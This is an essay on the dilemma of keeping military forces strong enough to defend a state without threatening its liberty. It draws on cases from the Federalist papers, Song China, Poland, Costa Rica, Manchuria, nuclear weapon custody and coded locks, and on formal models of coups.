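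In *The Federalist 41*, Madison argued that a country's enemies determine how much force it needs, and asked how defence could be "limited by those who cannot limit the force of offence". Charles VII of France had introduced a permanent peacetime army in the fifteenth century, and the rest of Europe had to copy him or submit to a single conqueror. Madison called such armies dangerous even where they were necessary, and said most of Europe had lost its liberties by keeping them. America could manage with few soldiers because its states were united and an ocean separated it from Europe. It could also rely on a navy, which a treacherous government could not turn against its own people.

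Madison's question has an answer if rivals agree to joint limits, as the naval powers did between the world wars. It also leaves out how one country's preparations affect another's. In *The Federalist 24*, Hamilton wrote that as the United States grew stronger, Britain and Spain would certainly add to their forces nearby. He took that as a reason for more American garrisons, but it could equally be a reason for caution, since each side's garrisons would then justify the other's.

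Hamilton's most interesting argument, in *The Federalist 8*, is that fear can lead people to accept military power over them. If the union broke up, the weaker states would raise armies first and give more power to their executives. Their neighbours would have to follow. People who lived under constant threat would come to see soldiers as protectors, then as superiors and finally as masters. Nobody would need to stage a coup, because citizens would become "willing to run the risk of being less free". Britain had escaped this, he thought, because the sea made a large army unnecessary.

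Brutus could have accepted nearly all of this. He and Hamilton both believed that large armies destroy freedom. Brutus wanted the Constitution to forbid such armies, but Hamilton thought a frightened people would raise one whatever the Constitution said, so he wanted to remove the danger that frightened them.

This argument has some merit. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US government locked up about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, with wide public support. But military strength doesn't reliably remove fear. The United States was among the strongest powers in history when its Army spied on protesters in the 1960s.

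### Adam Smith on professionals and secure rulers

In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith (1776) applied the division of labour to war. A weaver who spends a day drilling loses a day's income, so people in a commercial country stop drilling, even as their wealth makes them worth attacking. He also argued that guns had filled battlefields with noise, smoke and unseen danger, which made prompt obedience more important than skill with a weapon. Militiamen who saw their officer once a month would never obey as readily as soldiers who lived under his orders every day. Smith concluded that a well-trained standing army beats any militia.

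Smith's evidence was mostly ancient. Philip of Macedon's permanent army defeated the Greek militias. Hannibal's veterans defeated the Romans until the Romans had spent enough years in the field to become veterans too. Smith counted any militia that had served for several campaigns as a standing army. This is sensible, but it makes his rule that standing armies beat militias difficult to refute, because he can say that a winning militia had already become a standing army.

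Smith also told a story about Rome that bears on the guardianship dilemma. The frontier legions kept proclaiming their own generals emperor, so Diocletian or Constantine (Smith's sources disagreed about which) broke the legions up and scattered them among provincial towns. The soldiers took up trades and lost their discipline, and eventually they could not stop the German invaders. Political scientists now use the term coup-proofing for steps like these, which a ruler takes to make a coup harder. The timing fits Smith's account poorly, however, because the western empire lasted well over a century after Constantine's accession.

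Smith thought an army's danger to liberty depended on who its officers were. Caesar's and Cromwell's armies destroyed free institutions because their commanders had no stake in the existing constitution. But where the sovereign commands and the leading families supply the officers, an army "can never be dangerous to liberty". It may even help liberty, because a ruler with a loyal army can ignore rude and groundless complaints. A weak government has to punish every complaint, since a small riot could become a revolution within hours.

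The claim about murmurs explains why a secure ruler could tolerate dissent, but not why he would want to. Smith himself credited Peter the Great's standing army with enforcing all of Peter's other regulations, and Peter was not known for tolerating complaints. Officers from leading families also won't necessarily protect people outside those families. Smith was more cautious in *Of Arms*, from his earlier lectures. He thought well-connected officers made Britain's army less likely to turn on the government, but he added that armies had sometimes endangered liberty when the sovereign's own power was in dispute.

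### Song China and the loss of the north

Zhao Kuangyin, the founder of China's Song dynasty, was a general whose troops made him emperor in 960. North China had gone through five dynasties in the previous fifty-three years, and he did not want another general to take the throne the same way. He eased his senior commanders into retirement, and he and his successors divided control of the army. The office that could order troops to move did not lead them, and the generals who trained them had no power to move them. Units rotated between posts so that soldiers did not grow attached to a commander, and civilian officials often outranked military ones.

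These limits applied to command, and the army itself was enormous. It grew from about 380,000 men in the 970s to about 1.26 million in the 1040s. Cai Xiang, a finance official in the 1060s, estimated that it consumed five-sixths of the state's income.

In 1125 the Jurchens, a people from Manchuria who had founded the Jin dynasty ten years earlier, invaded Song China. They besieged the capital, Kaifeng, early in 1126. Li Gang, who organised the defence, put the besiegers at no more than 60,000 and the Song relief armies at more than 200,000. The court nevertheless bought the Jurchens off with money and a promise of territory. It then broke the promise and lost much of its army trying to save the city of Taiyuan. The Jurchens returned, took Kaifeng in January 1127 and carried off the reigning emperor and his father, and the Song never recovered the north.

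Chinese writers have long blamed the Song dynasty's defeat by the Jurchen on its preference for civilians over soldiers. That explanation is plausible, but the reformer Wang Anshi had given many units permanent commanders in the 1070s, half a century before the invasion. By the 1120s a single favourite, the eunuch Tong Guan, had held great power over the northern armies for years, which is nearly the opposite of divided command. The court also made decisions in 1126 that were bad enough to lose a war under almost any system.

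The Jurchens were also exceptionally good at war. They had just destroyed the Liao empire, whose rulers came from a tradition of mounted warfare and had not put civilian scholars in charge of their soldiers, as the Song had. The Song had always lacked good horse pasture and the mountain passes north of the plain, which an earlier regime had given away in 938.

The years after the court fled south are better evidence that the controls had weakened the army. The Song got better generals when it loosened control. Generals such as Yue Fei built armies that were loyal to them personally, and these armies fought the Jurchens to a standstill in the 1130s, although the southern rivers also helped by hampering cavalry. Looser control also led to the kind of mutiny that the dynasty's founder had feared. In 1129 two officers forced the emperor off the throne for a few weeks. In 1141 the court took the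 leading generals' armies away, and it soon had Yue Fei killed.

### Poland's ceiling of 24,000

Defoe had mocked admirers of medieval constitutions by pointing to how little freedom commoners had in Poland. Nineteen years later Poland adopted a capability limit much like the ones his opponents wanted, and for a similar reason: its nobles feared that their king, Augustus II, would use the troops he had brought from Saxony to make himself an absolute monarch. They rebelled in 1715, and Peter the Great of Russia stepped in as mediator. On 1 February 1717 the Polish parliament, the Sejm, met for a single day and accepted a settlement almost without debate. The settlement capped the army at 24,000 men, 18,000 for Poland and 6,000 for Lithuania, and sent most of the Saxon troops home.

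By the 1760s Prussia had about 150,000 soldiers, Austria had more, and Russia had around 300,000. In 1772 the three took about 211,000 square kilometres of Poland, home to more than four million people. They took more in 1793 and the rest in 1795.

Most historians attribute Poland's weakness more to its political system than to the limit on its army. This makes Poland a weaker example for Madison than it first appears, although it did limit its defence while its neighbours did not limit their offence. Any single deputy could end a session of the Sejm and cancel everything it had passed. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one Sejm managed to pass any laws. Poland could not enlarge its army without new taxes, and the army usually stayed well below the ceiling, so the ceiling cannot have been the main reason it was small. The settlement of 1717 even helped the soldiers by giving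 them a permanent source of pay, which they had lacked.

Russia's role complicates the case further, because a treaty of 1768 made Russia the guarantor of Poland's constitution, and Poles could no longer reform it without giving Russia a pretext to intervene. In 1788, when Russia was busy with other wars, the Sejm voted for an army of 100,000. The army had perhaps 70,000 men by 1792, when Russia invaded with about 98,000. The king gave up after ten weeks. Perhaps Poland should have rearmed decades earlier, but Russia might have invaded whenever it tried. The ceiling on the army's size did most harm as part of an arrangement that a hostile neighbour was ready to enforce.

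### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British government told its armed services to plan their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then head of the Treasury, had the ten-year period restart each day. The cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had seized Manchuria. The rule's supporters wanted to save money after a ruinous war and did not fear a coup, so the case can show how much a limit weakens a military but not whether it protects liberty.

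British defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million two years later, mostly because the First World War was over, and then to about £102 million in 1932. The effects were still visible during the Munich crisis of September 1938, when only about five of the 29 squadrons defending Britain flew the modern Hurricane and the Spitfire had barely entered service. When war came a year later, Britain sent four divisions to France in the first weeks, while France mobilised more than eighty.

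The rule's forecast of ten years without a great war was correct whenever it was made before September 1929. The rule ended more than seven years before the war began, yet Britain was still spending only about £137 million on defence in 1935–36. Ministers faced the Depression, an international disarmament conference and voters who dreaded another war. The Treasury also feared that heavy borrowing would ruin the economy Britain would need in a long conflict. Spending reached nearly £400 million in 1938–39.

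Historians most readily blame the rule for damaging industry. Arms firms closed or moved into other work during the lean years, and skilled workers left, so Britain could not quickly turn money into weapons when funding finally came. The historian David Edgerton disputes even this, arguing that interwar Britain remained one of the world's most heavily armed states, with a leading navy and a large arms industry.

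Late rearmament also had a benefit, because the air force spent much of its money on Hurricanes and Spitfires rather than biplanes. France had no Ten Year Rule and a far larger army, yet it fell in six weeks. The rule probably slowed the start of Britain's rearmament, but ministers' choices between 1932 and 1936 did more harm, and the Channel gave Britain time to repair it.

### The countries nobody writes about

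All three stories work backward from a disaster to a limit that might explain it, which is a bad way to find out whether limits cause disasters. Suppose ten of every hundred countries that limit their armies are later conquered, and so are ten of every hundred that don't. A historian could fill a book with the conquered countries that had limits, but the book would contain no evidence against limits.

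Few people remember the cases in which a country cut its army and wasn't invaded, because they are dull. Britain cut its army from about 230,000 men in 1815 to about 100,000 by the late 1820s, and no one invaded. In 1784 the American Congress discharged all but 80 soldiers of its old army, and Britain did not try to reconquer the country. The American example doesn't wholly support opponents of armies, because in 1791 a confederacy of Native nations, defending their land in the Ohio country, destroyed a hastily assembled US force and killed more than 600 of its soldiers.

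The count should also include strong armies that failed. Smith cited Prussia's soldiers as the best trained in Europe, but Napoleon routed their army in a single day in October 1806 and entered Berlin less than two weeks later.

The opposite bias is also possible. Countries often limit their armies because they are already safe, as Hamilton said of Britain, and their survival then makes the limits look harmless. A fair comparison would use countries that faced similar dangers and differed mainly in how tightly they limited their forces. Researchers try to approximate this with statistical studies of wars, but it can't be done with three famous defeats alone.

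### Costa Rica without an army

On 1 December 1948 José Figueres, who had just won a short civil war, abolished Costa Rica's army. The 1949 constitution made the ban permanent, but it allows the government to raise forces for national defence or under an agreement among American states. It therefore avoids Hamilton's complaint that a banned army cannot form until the enemy has arrived. Figueres acted partly from idealism and partly because the army had served the side he defeated.

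Abolition did not remove the danger immediately. In April 1949 Figueres's security minister seized barracks in the capital and tried to overthrow him. The attempt failed, and nobody has taken power by force in Costa Rica since.

The obvious objection is that other countries protect Costa Rica. Exiles invaded from Nicaragua within days of the army's abolition, and again in January 1955. Both times Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States under a mutual defence treaty. In 1955 the United States also sold it four fighter planes for a dollar each, and the invasion collapsed. On this view, Costa Rica still depends on an army, but one that American taxpayers fund. Its protection has not always been military, however. When Nicaraguan troops occupied a disputed wetland in 2010, Costa Rica took the case to the International Court of Justice and won in 2015.

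The objection explains Costa Rica's survival better than its freedom from coups. Guatemala, Honduras, El Salvador and Panama belonged to the same defence treaty and lived under the same American power, but they kept their armies, which repeatedly overthrew governments. This comparison favours Brutus, but it is imperfect because Costa Rica was already unusual in having a long habit of elections and an army that had last seized power in 1917. Haiti had no such habit when it disbanded its army in 1995, and nine years later former soldiers helped lead the revolt that drove out its president.

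## A third position: strong forces under civilian command

Most democracies pay for strong forces and rely mainly on command limits, rather than abolishing their armies, as Costa Rica did, or accepting a fixed ceiling on them, as Poland did. Defenders of this arrangement think a large army that obeys elected leaders is safer than a small one that doesn't.

Defenders of this position disagree about how to ensure that the military obeys civilians. Samuel Huntington relied on the professional ethic of officers. Morris Janowitz, Peter Feaver and Eliot Cohen each thought Huntington had misunderstood how soldiers and politicians deal with each other.

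### Huntington's two methods

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Huntington called the older method subjective control, in which one civilian group or institution binds the army to itself. He pointed out that an English king was as much a civilian as Parliament was, so their long quarrel was over which civilians should control the army. William III, who led his troops in battle, fits this description poorly. The landowner-led militia that Trenchard and Moyle wanted would have tied the army to a social class. Modern dictatorships use party officials and rival armed forces, which overlaps with coup-proofing.

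Subjective control causes trouble because a country has many civilian groups. If one of them controls the army, the others have good reason to want control for themselves, and a change of government puts the army's loyalty in doubt.

Huntington preferred objective control, a bargain in which civilians decide whether to fight and what for, while officers decide how to fight and stay out of politics in return. Officers may give advice and argue for military needs, but they must then carry out the civilians' decision even if it "runs violently counter" to their military judgement (quoted in Blankshain 2020, *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*). Huntington expected officers who spent their careers mastering war to lose interest in governing. He also thought politicians would get better armies if they stopped interfering in professional matters. According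 to the Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms*, he believed objective control maximises both obedience and fighting power. If he was right, the guardianship dilemma largely disappears.

Huntington also argued, in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956, reprinted 2012), that the safeguards in the US Constitution suited the eighteenth century but obstructed civilian control in the twentieth. Because the president and Congress share authority over the forces, a general who loses an argument with one can appeal to the other, which draws officers into politics. Deborah Avant's comparison of Britain and the United States, which Blankshain cites, offers some evidence for this. Avant found that divisions among civilians can make a military slower to adapt when civilians want it to.

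The main weakness of Huntington's theory is a circular definition. He used "professionalism" to mean training, expertise and career structure, but also the belief that soldiers should obey civilians. An officer who meddles in politics is therefore unprofessional by definition, so no case can count against the theory. Risa Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, adds that officers who think of themselves as professionals may not notice when their actions are political.

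Germany is a serious problem for separating the two meanings. Its officers had the best professional training in Europe before 1914, but by 1918 General Erich Ludendorff was close to running the country. Huntington thought German civilian control had worked until the First World War. *The American Civil-Military Relationship* (2025), an essay by a military historian, replies that the army had escaped meaningful civilian oversight decades earlier.

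American surveys also suggest that training doesn't reliably produce the ethic. Risa Brooks reports that in the late 1990s, 28 per cent of veterans who had held high positions told pollsters that an officer could properly resign over an "unwise" order. In 2013 the figure was 63 per cent, and 23 per cent said an officer should resist carrying out such an order, even at the risk of a court-martial. Different organisations ran the two surveys, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Resigning also leaves the decision with civilians, although a famous general can make it politically damaging. Resisting the order, as 23 per cent favoured, is harder to reconcile with Huntington's view.

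### Three disagreements with Huntington

Janowitz, a sociologist, doubted that officers could live as a separate caste. *The Professional Soldier* (1960) drew on the careers of several hundred generals and admirals and on interviews with more than a hundred officers. Janowitz found that military work was becoming more like civilian work. More than nine in ten Army enlisted men had purely military jobs in the Civil War, but fewer than three in ten did after the Korean War. The rest were mechanics, clerks, technicians and so on.

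Janowitz also thought nuclear weapons had made total victory a poor goal. He wanted a "constabulary force", defined partly by its commitment to "the minimum use of force" (quoted by the Australian Army Research Centre). *Military professionalism and civil control* (Larson, 1974) contrasts this with Huntington's officers, who pursue victory efficiently and leave non-military considerations to others. Janowitz's officers would need to understand politics, and they would obey because they shared the values of the society they served. But this is a safeguard only if those values are decent, since an army close to a public that hates a minority may hate it too.

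Feaver complained that Janowitz and Huntington both relied on soldiers choosing to submit. In *Armed Servants* (2003), he treated civilians as employers and officers as employees who know more about the job than their employers. Officers "work" when they do what civilians want and "shirk" when they pursue their own preferences, however energetically. *Agency Theory*, an essay on whether the model suits African democracies, compares civilians to a driver at a garage. The driver needs the mechanic to say what is wrong with the car, but the mechanic earns more from expensive repairs. Similarly, a general who dislikes a proposed mission can say that it would take an enormous number of troops.

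Civilians can monitor officers more closely, but this takes time and erodes goodwill. They can also punish shirking. Economists who use such models usually assume that employers will punish any shirking they catch, but Feaver dropped this assumption because politicians are sometimes afraid of popular generals. Suppose civilians detect half of all shirking and punish a fifth of what they detect. An officer who shirks then has only a one in ten chance of being punished, and may risk it.

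Feaver's evidence against Huntington came from the Cold War. Huntington had written that the United States could meet the Soviet threat only if its liberal society became more conservative and gave officers autonomy. But Feaver, quoted in the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, writes that by many of Huntington's own indicators "civilians did not adopt the objective control mechanism". Civilians kept checking on the military, and the United States still prevailed. This is strong evidence against the claim that objective control was necessary, but much weaker evidence that monitoring works better, since the Soviet economy might have failed under either arrangement.

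Shirking is also hard to tell from honest advice. In 1992 Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey told the Senate that ending the fighting in Bosnia would take about 400,000 troops. NATO sent about 60,000 in 1995, but they were policing a peace agreement, and McCaffrey had been asked about imposing one. The smaller force therefore doesn't show that he exaggerated because the military didn't want to go.

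Feaver holds that "civilians have the right to be wrong", so a general who correctly predicts a disaster must still obey. By 2025 he put more weight on the norms that build trust between civilians and the military, which brought him somewhat closer to Huntington. He also doubted that his model fits countries where coups are a real danger. A president there who wants to punish a general may need other generals to make the arrest.

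Eliot Cohen argued against the idea that politicians should leave military operations to commanders. *Supreme Command* (2002) studies Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, who all questioned their commanders closely and sometimes overruled them. In 1947 Ben-Gurion spent weeks interrogating the leaders of the Haganah, the main Jewish militia in Palestine. He concluded, correctly, that they were preparing to fight local irregulars when they would soon face the armies of Arab states. Cohen called this relationship between civilian leaders and commanders an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak bluntly but the civilian decides.

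Blankshain objects that Cohen chose a handful of cases in which intervention went well. These cases refute the claim that civilian meddling always harms an army, but they don't show how often it helps. Intervention can also go badly, as it did when Hitler constantly overruled his generals. Even a less extreme civilian can stop hearing useful advice, as Risa Brooks argued about planning for the aftermath of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld was firmly in charge, but his quarrels with the Army over other reforms had cut short discussion that might have improved the plan. The leaders Cohen studied, by contrast, kept asking questions as well as getting their way.

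### Japan's army in Manchuria, 1931

Japan's 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy. The army's General Staff reported to him, not the cabinet, so the prime minister had no legal power to order troops to advance or stop. The emperor seldom intervened on his own initiative, which left most decisions to senior officers.

The Kwantung Army guarded a Japanese railway in Manchuria. On the night of 18 September 1931, some of its officers set off a small explosion on the line near Mukden. They blamed Chinese soldiers and took the city by the next day. The cabinet resolved to keep the fighting from spreading, but the officers carried on. On 21 September General Hayashi Senjūrō, who commanded Japan's army in Korea, sent troops across the border to help them, though the emperor had not ordered it. The next day the cabinet agreed to pay for those troops. Within five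 months the Kwantung Army held most of Manchuria.

Only a very strict capability limit could have prevented this. The Kwantung Army had only about 10,000 men, and Japan had cut four divisions from its army in 1925. The Chinese forces in the region were far larger, but many had orders not to resist.

The command's independence only partly explains the officers' disobedience. They also ignored the army's own leaders in Tokyo, who had urged restraint, so they might have broken a better law just as readily. In Feaver's model, obedience depends partly on whether officers expect to be punished. In 1928 a Kwantung Army colonel had arranged the murder of Zhang Zuolin, the Chinese warlord who ruled Manchuria. The prime minister had promised the emperor a court-martial, but the army protected the colonel, who only lost his post, and the prime minister resigned. The plotters of 1931 could therefore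 reasonably expect lenient treatment, and Hayashi went on to become prime minister in 1937.

The army's legal independence probably mattered most in making punishment difficult, because the army controlled its own discipline. The cabinet controlled the money, but it chose to pay while facing an excited public and officers who had already discussed a coup that year.

### Truman dismisses MacArthur

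In early 1951 President Harry Truman wanted to negotiate an end to the Korean War. Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American and allied forces there, wanted to extend it to China. Truman feared this would bring in the Soviet Union. *The American Civil-Military Relationship* recounts that MacArthur told Spain and Portugal he intended to widen the war, but Truman's evidence for this was mostly secret. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House, Joseph Martin, read out a letter from MacArthur criticising the president's strategy. Within a week Truman dismissed MacArthur, who gave up his command and flew home to enormous crowds.

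Truman didn't need a smaller army to dismiss General MacArthur. The armed forces were growing quickly at the time, and he had clear legal authority to remove a general. But he also had the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, who told the Senate that they opposed a wider war. The dismissal was deeply unpopular, and it would have been much riskier if the Chiefs had agreed with MacArthur.

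The dispute also shows how hard it is to draw Huntington's line between military and political decisions. Bombing bases in China was a way to protect American troops, as MacArthur argued, but it might also have started a world war, as Truman feared. Feaver answers that civilians decide which decisions belong to civilians. That settles the matter, but it leaves officers with only as much autonomy as politicians choose to give them.

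In the same week, Truman approved the transfer of nine nuclear cores to the Air Force for possible use in the Far East. Some historians think he wanted a commander he could trust there before the bombs arrived.

### Who may hold the bomb

Nuclear weapons are the fullest test of the third position, because the United States wanted as much destructive power as it could get but worried about who could release it. The Army had run the wartime project that built the first bombs, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the programme to the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members. The commission owned the bomb material and took custody of the bombs. Private contractors ran many of the plants but had no say in how the weapons were used. People now cite this precedent in arguments about AI companies.

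Custody was a physical barrier as well as a legal one. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, which the commission could store separately. The armed forces could have complete weapons only if the president ordered a transfer.

In July 1948 the Secretary of Defense, James Forrestal, asked Truman to give the military custody of the atomic bombs. The services argued that troops needed experience with weapons they might have to use, and that waiting for a handover after a surprise attack would waste time. Truman refused. Forrestal recorded that the president didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb.

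The military's objection became stronger after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, because a delay of hours mattered more once an enemy might destroy the bombs before anyone had assembled them. Dwight Eisenhower began transferring large numbers of weapons to the military in 1953, and by the end of the decade it held most of the stockpile. Newer designs had the core sealed inside, so civilians could no longer store it separately. Eisenhower also gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president.

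Civilian custody thus lasted only until it reduced readiness too much. Its replacement came out of a tour of NATO bases in Europe in late 1960 by members of Congress and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist. They saw American bombs loaded on allied aircraft, in one case guarded by a single young American soldier. The United States still had legal custody of those bombs, but one would have been easy to steal.

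In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Until someone enters the right code, the lock blocks electrical signals the weapon needs to detonate. Higher commanders keep the code and release it after the president authorises the weapon's use. Later locks also disable the weapon after several wrong guesses. Soldiers can guard a locked bomb, move it and practise loading it, but they can't set off a nuclear explosion.

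The lock limits who can order the bomb's use while reducing military capability very little. The bomb is as powerful as before and can stay on the aircraft. The military also keeps the same number of bombs, which governments later tried to reduce by treaty. The lock may even have increased what the military could do, because Congress might otherwise have pressed for some weapons to be brought home.

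In an earlier book, *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), Feaver used the phrase "always/never" for what civilians require of these weapons. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and they must never explode otherwise, whether through accident, theft or disobedience. Meeting the second demand makes the first harder to meet, because each added safeguard is another part that can fail. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion. But a few years later, engineers found that a safety device could jam in some warheads for the Navy's Polaris missiles, and that many of those warheads might not have exploded when fired.

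Officers objected that coded locks might malfunction and that typing in a code took time in an emergency. They worried most that a Soviet strike on Washington could kill everyone able to send the codes, leaving thousands of working weapons useless. The Navy kept coded locks off its submarine missiles until the 1990s because submarines are hard to reach by radio. It required several crew members to act together instead.

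Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the locks were installed but did not give civilians the control over launches that they thought they had.

Some officers also found the idea insulting. When British officials considered such controls in the 1960s, the Royal Navy replied that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. British missile submarines can still fire without a code from London.

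No officer in either country has ever used a nuclear weapon without permission, so we can't show from the record that locks prevented anything. The main argument for locks is that even a small chance of an unauthorised nuclear explosion is worth removing when doing so burdens the military so little. The burden is small partly because a president would use these weapons once, if ever, whereas an infantry battalion couldn't fight if every rifle needed a code from the capital.

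### Orders from the rightful commander

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. A launch officer can use codes to check that an order is genuine, but not whether the president had a good reason to give it.

The following year, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. The instruction may have been prudent, but he had no clear authority to give it. It depended on generals' willingness to delay a command from their elected commander in chief, which they should not do under the third position.

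The historian Richard Kohn (1997) notes that savage autocracies need obedient armies as much as democracies do. The Communist Party controlled the Soviet army for some seventy years. In June 1962, party leaders sent troops against striking workers in Novocherkassk, and soldiers shot and killed more than twenty people. This counts as a success if civilian command is the only criterion.

Elections make such orders less likely but don't rule out misuse. Rosa Brooks writes that Trump's dismissals in 2025 went well beyond the Joint Chiefs, to the heads of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, among others. She thinks the message to officers was that displeasing the president would end their careers. That is close to how the employer in Feaver's model is supposed to behave. In that model, fear of punishment makes officers obey, but the same fear can silence a military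 lawyer who warns that an order is illegal.

*The American Civil-Military Relationship* tries to close this gap by placing an obligation on civilians too. Officers stay out of politics, and in return politicians don't use the army in domestic politics. Both obligations were strained in 2020, when Trump asked General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to use troops to break up protests. Milley refused, and later apologised for appearing in uniform at a presidential photo opportunity. The essay warns against hoping that the army will rescue a democracy by overthrowing a bad president. It proposes returning more authority over the military to Congress, although Huntington blamed Congress's share of that authority for drawing officers into politics.

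## Does guarding against the army cost a country its wars?

Suppose a country has to choose between a weak army and a strong one for the next ten years. The weak army would lose 40 per cent of its wars and would have a 1 per cent chance of seizing power during the decade. The strong army would lose 10 per cent of its wars but would have an 8 per cent chance of seizing power. All the numbers in this example are invented.

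Each army's total risk is the chance of war times the chance of losing it, plus the chance of a coup. If the chance of war is 30 per cent, the weak army's total is 13 per cent (12 from defeat and 1 from a coup) and the strong army's is 11 per cent. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, the totals are 5 and 9 per cent, and the weak army is safer. The totals are equal when the chance of war is about 23 per cent.

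| Army | Wars lost | Coup risk | Total at a 10% chance of war | Total at a 30% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Strong | 10% | 8% | 9% | 11% |
| Strong, with a lower coup risk | 10% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Strong, with a lower coup risk, but fights worse | 30% | 2% | 5% | 11% |

A strong army whose coup risk falls to 2 per cent does better than both a weak army and an ordinary strong one, unless the chance of war is below about 3 per cent. But if the steps that lower the coup risk also make the army lose 30 per cent of its wars, most of the advantage disappears. It then does no better than the weak army when war is unlikely, or than the ordinary strong army when war is likely.

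Trenchard, Fletcher and Brutus would have called the 8 per cent far too low. Hamilton and Madison would have objected that the chance of war depends on which army the country has. If weakness raised that chance from 10 to 25 per cent, the weak army's total would rise from 5 to 11 per cent. Huntington and Feaver, despite their differences, both thought civilians could bring the 8 per cent down without making the army worse at fighting.

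The sum also treats a coup and a lost war as equally bad. Someone who thinks a coup is twice as bad should prefer the weak army until the chance of war reaches about 47 per cent. The sum leaves out the danger that an obedient army will carry out a government's orders to act against the public.

### Three models of the dilemma

One way to keep soldiers loyal is to pay them so well that a coup isn't worth the risk. *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) models when a government can do this, and *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie, 2014) summarises the result. The model has two periods and two actors, an army and a civilian government. If the government can commit in the first period to paying a high wage in the second, it does so. If it can't, soldiers have no reason to trust the offer, and the government keeps the army small to prevent a coup. A government that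 cannot make a credible promise may therefore have to keep its army small even when war is likely.

*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models a country where a rich elite rules poorer citizens. A democracy would tax the rich to pay for public goods, so the elite may build an army to suppress demands for the vote. The elite can then pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or pay them less and risk a coup.

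If democracy arrives anyway, the new government inherits an army that the elite built for repression, and everyone expects it to cut that army as soon as it can. It can pay soldiers well today, but they won't believe its promises about later years, and today's pay alone may not be enough to keep them from seizing power. A foreign enemy makes the promises more believable, because the democracy will still need its army. Oil or other natural resources make a coup more likely, because soldiers who seize power also get the income from those resources.

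McMahon and Slantchev object that no government can disband an army overnight, so fear of a coup should make it keep paying its soldiers. But that fear lasts only until the reform is finished, and the soldiers can foresee this.

In McMahon and Slantchev's own model, a general who seizes power also inherits the country's enemies, a point that gets little attention in the other two. A ruler chooses a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is in charge afterwards faces an outside threat, which could be a foreign army or a rebellion. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. The general's strength is his resources multiplied by his competence, and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1.

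In McMahon and Slantchev's graphs, ruling the country is worth 1 to the general and losing everything is worth 0. His privileges under the present ruler are worth 0.25, and attempting a coup reduces his total by 0.3. If his army has a strength of 4, he would beat the guards four times in five.

If the outside threat has a strength of 1, he would also beat it four times in five. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3, or 0.34, while loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.20, so he rebels. If the threat has a strength of 4, he would beat it only half the time. A coup is then worth 0.10 and loyalty 0.125, so he stays loyal. He would still lose 0.3 by staging a coup, but he would be less likely to keep the country afterwards.

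More generally, write *s* for the army's strength, *b* for the general's privileges, *c* for the cost of a coup and *T* for the strength of the threat. The general stays loyal when

*T* ≥ (*s*/*c*) × [*s*/(*s* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can use this condition to avoid coups. Against a threat of 4, she can safely give the general as much strength as she would like. Against a threat of 1, she would like to give him a strength of 3 but can safely give him only about 2.2, which cuts her chance of surviving the threat from 75 to 69 per cent. So the dilemma is weaker than most writers had supposed, but against a small threat the ruler must still keep the army weaker than she would like to avoid a coup.

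The danger of a coup returns when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler doesn't. If she prepares for a large threat and it turns out to be small, the general rebels. If she prepares for a small one and it turns out to be large, he stays loyal, but her chance of survival is about 35 per cent instead of 50. She can't rely on his estimate, because a general who wants more troops has a reason to exaggerate.

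One important assumption is that whatever helps an army win a war helps it equally in a coup. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that submarines and fighter jets may be exceptions. Trenchard and Madison held a similar view of navies.

The other assumption is that a general who fails to defeat the threat loses everything. That is plausible if the threat is a foreign conqueror, but Paine argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have less reason to save a ruler from a popular uprising. Amegashie similarly separates what it takes to prevent a coup from what it takes to get soldiers to fight the public. Amegashie thinks Hosni Mubarak's army was unlikely to overthrow him on its own initiative, but in 2011 the army declined to use force against the crowds, and he fell.

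The evidence on war and coups partly supports McMahon and Slantchev. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) found that the risk of coups falls during prolonged wars between states. This may be because generals fear the enemy, but it may also be because troops at the front are poorly placed to seize the capital.

In *Soldiers or Bureaucrats*, Leon (2009) used data on civilian governments from 1965 to 1999 and found that coups were least likely in countries that were at war either rarely or very often. Leon argues that a politician in a safe country can put the army to work on roads and airports, which leaves it unprepared for a war or a coup. In a country that fights constantly, generals don't want the distraction of governing. In a country between these extremes, the politician needs an army that is ready to fight, but war isn't likely enough to put the generals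 off governing.

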